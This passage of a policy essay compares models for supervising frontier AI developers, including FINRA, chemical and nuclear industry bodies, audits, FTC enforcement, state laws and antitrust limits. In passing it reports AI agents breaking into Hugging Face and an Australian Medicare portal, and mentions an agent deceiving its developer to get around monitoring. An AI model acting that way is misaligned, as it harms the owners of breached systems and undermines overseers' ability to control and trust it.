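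Supervision also affects how many rules a self-regulator writes. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, argues that an unsupervised industry body will write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He proposes a supervisor that can request a rule on a given subject by a deadline and impose its own if the industry's answer is inadequate. Companies would then have a reason to act before the supervisor does, since they would rather write the rule themselves. Thomas also notes that American constitutional law does not let a private body's rules take legal effect without government approval. An unsupervised body could therefore bind only the companies that agreed to its rules.

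The choice of supervisor is less obvious than the comparison with FINRA suggests. The July plan named the SEC, but Thomas thinks the SEC lacks the expertise to test models for biological or cyber threats, and would build a supervisor around CAISI instead. The SEC also seems not to be the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators, although Fortune (2026) described it that way, because Thomas cites similar bodies in electricity, futures trading and horse racing.

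FINRA's record is mixed. Its examiners visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his enormous fraud, although he ran it through an advisory business that was the SEC's responsibility. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but other firms hired many of them, so FINRA evidently lets many offenders keep working. However, the economists could count these offenders because FINRA, unlike COPE and arXiv, publishes disciplinary records.

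AI would also be harder to examine than brokerage. Investigators know what it looks like when a broker steals from a client, but there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate can become outdated when the developer changes the system, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The article also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

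### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care. In 1988 the main American trade association made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. In the early years they assessed their own compliance, and the association had no explicit penalty for those that fell short.

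In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used a federal inventory of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare factories owned by the programme's members with those of other chemical companies, allowing for each factory's size and type of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies with relatively dirty factories were also more likely to have joined. They had the most to gain from the programme's reputation, and because nobody checked, they could benefit from it without reducing their emissions.

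The programme may have been better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that it made accidents at members' plants much less likely, though a companion study by the same researchers found that it increased pollution. None of this evidence is conclusive, because companies chose whether to join. But the pattern makes sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its staff, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. An AI standards body might similarly find it easier to get developers to protect their trade secrets than to delay a product that endangers other people.

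American nuclear operators had more success. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant roughly every two years and grade it.

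The best-known account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* by Joseph Rees (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a selfish reason to care how the others behaved. INPO used this by revealing the plants' grades at a private meeting of chief executives, where the head of a badly run company had to face his peers. A poor grade could also raise a plant's insurance costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed up INPO and could shut a plant down.

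Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect until the government acted. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board of directors, and top executives soon left.

It is hard to say how much of the industry's later safety record is due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979. Both bodies missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid.

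Frontier developers share some of the nuclear operators' fears. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, people called for controls on the whole industry. But American electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so an engineer could tell another company about a faulty valve without losing a customer. An AI developer that describes its safety problems to Google or OpenAI is informing a direct competitor. INPO also kept its grades secret, which encouraged operators to be frank. It could do this because the NRC did its own inspections and published the results. The planned AI authority has no equivalent regulator alongside it to inspect developers and publish what it finds.

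### Other ways to organise oversight

Under a 2025 proposal for private governance, government would authorise several private regulators instead of relying on a single industry body. Developers could choose which regulator to join, or join none. A developer that met its regulator's heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm users caused with its models. The regulators could compete by finding cheaper or better ways to check compliance, and government could withdraw authorisation from any that performed badly.

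The obvious objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. The government would have to notice the leniency before an accident revealed it, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was meant to supply. The legal protection is also a serious concession, because it would weaken the fear of lawsuits, one of the few things that make a selfish developer care about harm to outsiders. But the protection would cover only misuse by users, so a developer would presumably still be liable if its own agents broke into someone's computers.

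Under Thomas's proposal, developers would appoint safety officers to sign off on important evaluations. The self-regulator could put pressure on these officers individually by requiring them to hold a licence, which they could lose for approving a dishonest test. The officers would also meet in a committee with a direct line to the self-regulator's board, so an officer who was worried about a model could tell someone outside the company.

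A licensed officer, like the "AI Architect" proposed in 2020, could stop a company from releasing a model only if the release required the officer's signature, and no American law currently requires one. Licensing could also make the officer a scapegoat for executives' decisions. Because there are only a handful of employers, an officer who refused to sign might struggle to find another job.

Independent audits need less legal support, and the companies already accept them in principle. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed that auditors check each year whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and companies could respond to problems before the report became final. The report would go confidentially to a federally supervised self-regulator. Later audits would test compliance with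 common standards.

An audit of this first kind could give a clean result to a company that followed a weak framework. Limiting auditors to a narrow set of documents protects trade secrets, but auditors who see only what they expected to see may miss something important. Industry funding is also a problem. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry-funded evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued risky securities paid the agencies that rated them. It proposes letting industry pay for shared testing equipment but using only neutral funding to define what "safe" means.

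Google lists the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a model. Congress created the board in 2002 to inspect auditors, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, American accountants had largely policed their own audits. Google also lists the American Medical Association as a regulator of doctors, but membership is voluntary and state boards issue medical licences.

Direct regulation would give the decision to a government agency. About a month before Hassabis published his essay, Amodei suggested a framework modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aviation, SiliconANGLE reported. An agency can compel access to a model and forbid its release whether or not the company wants to join a self-regulatory body.

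Thomas doubts that an American agency would do this well. He estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. The president can also now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a regulator might be strict or lenient depending on politics. The president could not dismiss a self-regulator's board this way. Congress could raise the limit on pay, but the objection about political control is harder to answer, although a supervised self-regulator also has a political supervisor.

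The government's conduct in 2026 partly supports his worry. Thomas writes that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 after its release, and that the White House later put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) said the administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. Developers can't prepare to meet criteria they haven't been told. ARI proposes that the federal government hold every developer's safety framework to published minimum standards.

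Direct regulation does not remove the need to trust companies either. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Britain has taken a softer approach to frontier AI. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute will contribute its expertise to industry standards but is not trying to mandate requirements.

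### How law gives force to a promise

Breaking a voluntary commitment can be illegal. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choices. An AI company could therefore face a case if it advertises that it tests every model for dangerous abilities but doesn't do so. The FTC has used the same power for decades against companies that break their own privacy policies.

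In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer. It asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC does not appear to have accused either company of breaking the law.

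This kind of law has limits. A vague promise to be responsible is hard to prove false. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its rule against training models without suitable safeguards, and an honest change of mind is not usually deceptive. For a first offence, the FTC generally gets an order to behave better rather than a fine. Violating that order can be expensive, though. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating one on privacy. If the law punishes only false promises, a company's lawyers may advise it to promise less.

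California dealt with this problem by making the promise compulsory in SB 53, its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and not retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of their revenue for the year.

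The law largely lets the company decide what goes in the framework. It also defines incidents fairly narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI might not have had to report its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. An agent deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

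The membership threshold is another weakness. Both Google and Thomas would temporarily base membership of a self-regulator on SB 53's definition of a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below that figure, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms have made computing power a poor measure of which models are dangerous. Google wants to replace the threshold quickly with a test of what models can do, and Thomas would have the supervisor, rather than the industry, update it.

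New York's version, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. ARI counted three states with laws on safety frameworks by August 2026. The third is probably Illinois, because OpenAI cited its bill, SB 315, alongside the New York and California laws when it proposed a federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt the content of the state laws and then override them. That would give developers one set of rules, but states could no longer strengthen theirs if the federal rules turned out to be weak. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will also matter outside the state.

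The European Union goes further by specifying what a developer's framework should cover. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act makes the underlying duties law. For the most advanced models, signatories agree to assess risks such as help with weapons and loss of control, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and report serious incidents. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, but it still has to meet the legal duties another way.

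Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This arrangement resembles a supervised self-regulator in one useful way, because companies helped write the code and a public body can punish them for ignoring the duties it covers. The Commission has had little time to use this power, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

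### What rivals may agree on

Competition law limits what the planned standards authority could do, because its members are rivals and American courts are suspicious of agreements between rivals to limit competition. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) expects a bare agreement to restrain AI innovation to fail in court, although a serious enough threat might change that. He argues that competitors can't be trusted to choose the right amount of innovation because they will choose the most profitable amount.

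Courts are much more tolerant of technical standards. They ask whether the group has market power and whether the standard actually limits competition on price or quality. Hovenkamp cites the *Eliason* case, in which a court upheld a private body's standards for commercial refrigerators and required a manufacturer who objected to show discrimination or plainly unreasonable conduct. By this reasoning, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could probably agree legally on how to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Agreeing not to release new models for six months would be far riskier legally. A coordinated slowdown is therefore the part of Hassabis's proposal that most needs government backing.

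Companies can also use standard-setting to exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring organised votes within a fire-safety association to keep plastic pipes out of its code, regardless of their merits. In *Hydrolevel*, competitors used false statements to get an engineering society to disapprove another company's valve. The Supreme Court allowed antitrust liability in both cases.

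Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Some reasonable safety rules would benefit those developers. For example, if the authority required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release, it would exclude all open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. The rule would address a real danger but also remove cheap competitors, so outsiders would struggle to tell why it was adopted. A board with a majority of independent members and published reasons for each decision would make abuse harder. Thomas would also have members elect the industry's representatives instead of giving each company a seat, so that no single developer could easily push through a rule that favoured it.

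The companies could ask Congress for an exemption from antitrust law. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill that would create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is easier to justify for a broad exemption than for a narrow one, because warning rivals about a new kind of attack doesn't raise prices or keep competitors out of the market.

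Thomas suggests that the president could, without a new law, use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The group could write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI, and the government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the approved versions. This would give the standards authority a supervisor and its members a commercial reason to stay. But the plan depends on the White House, which let its own draft order stall and told the companies to settle the matter among themselves.
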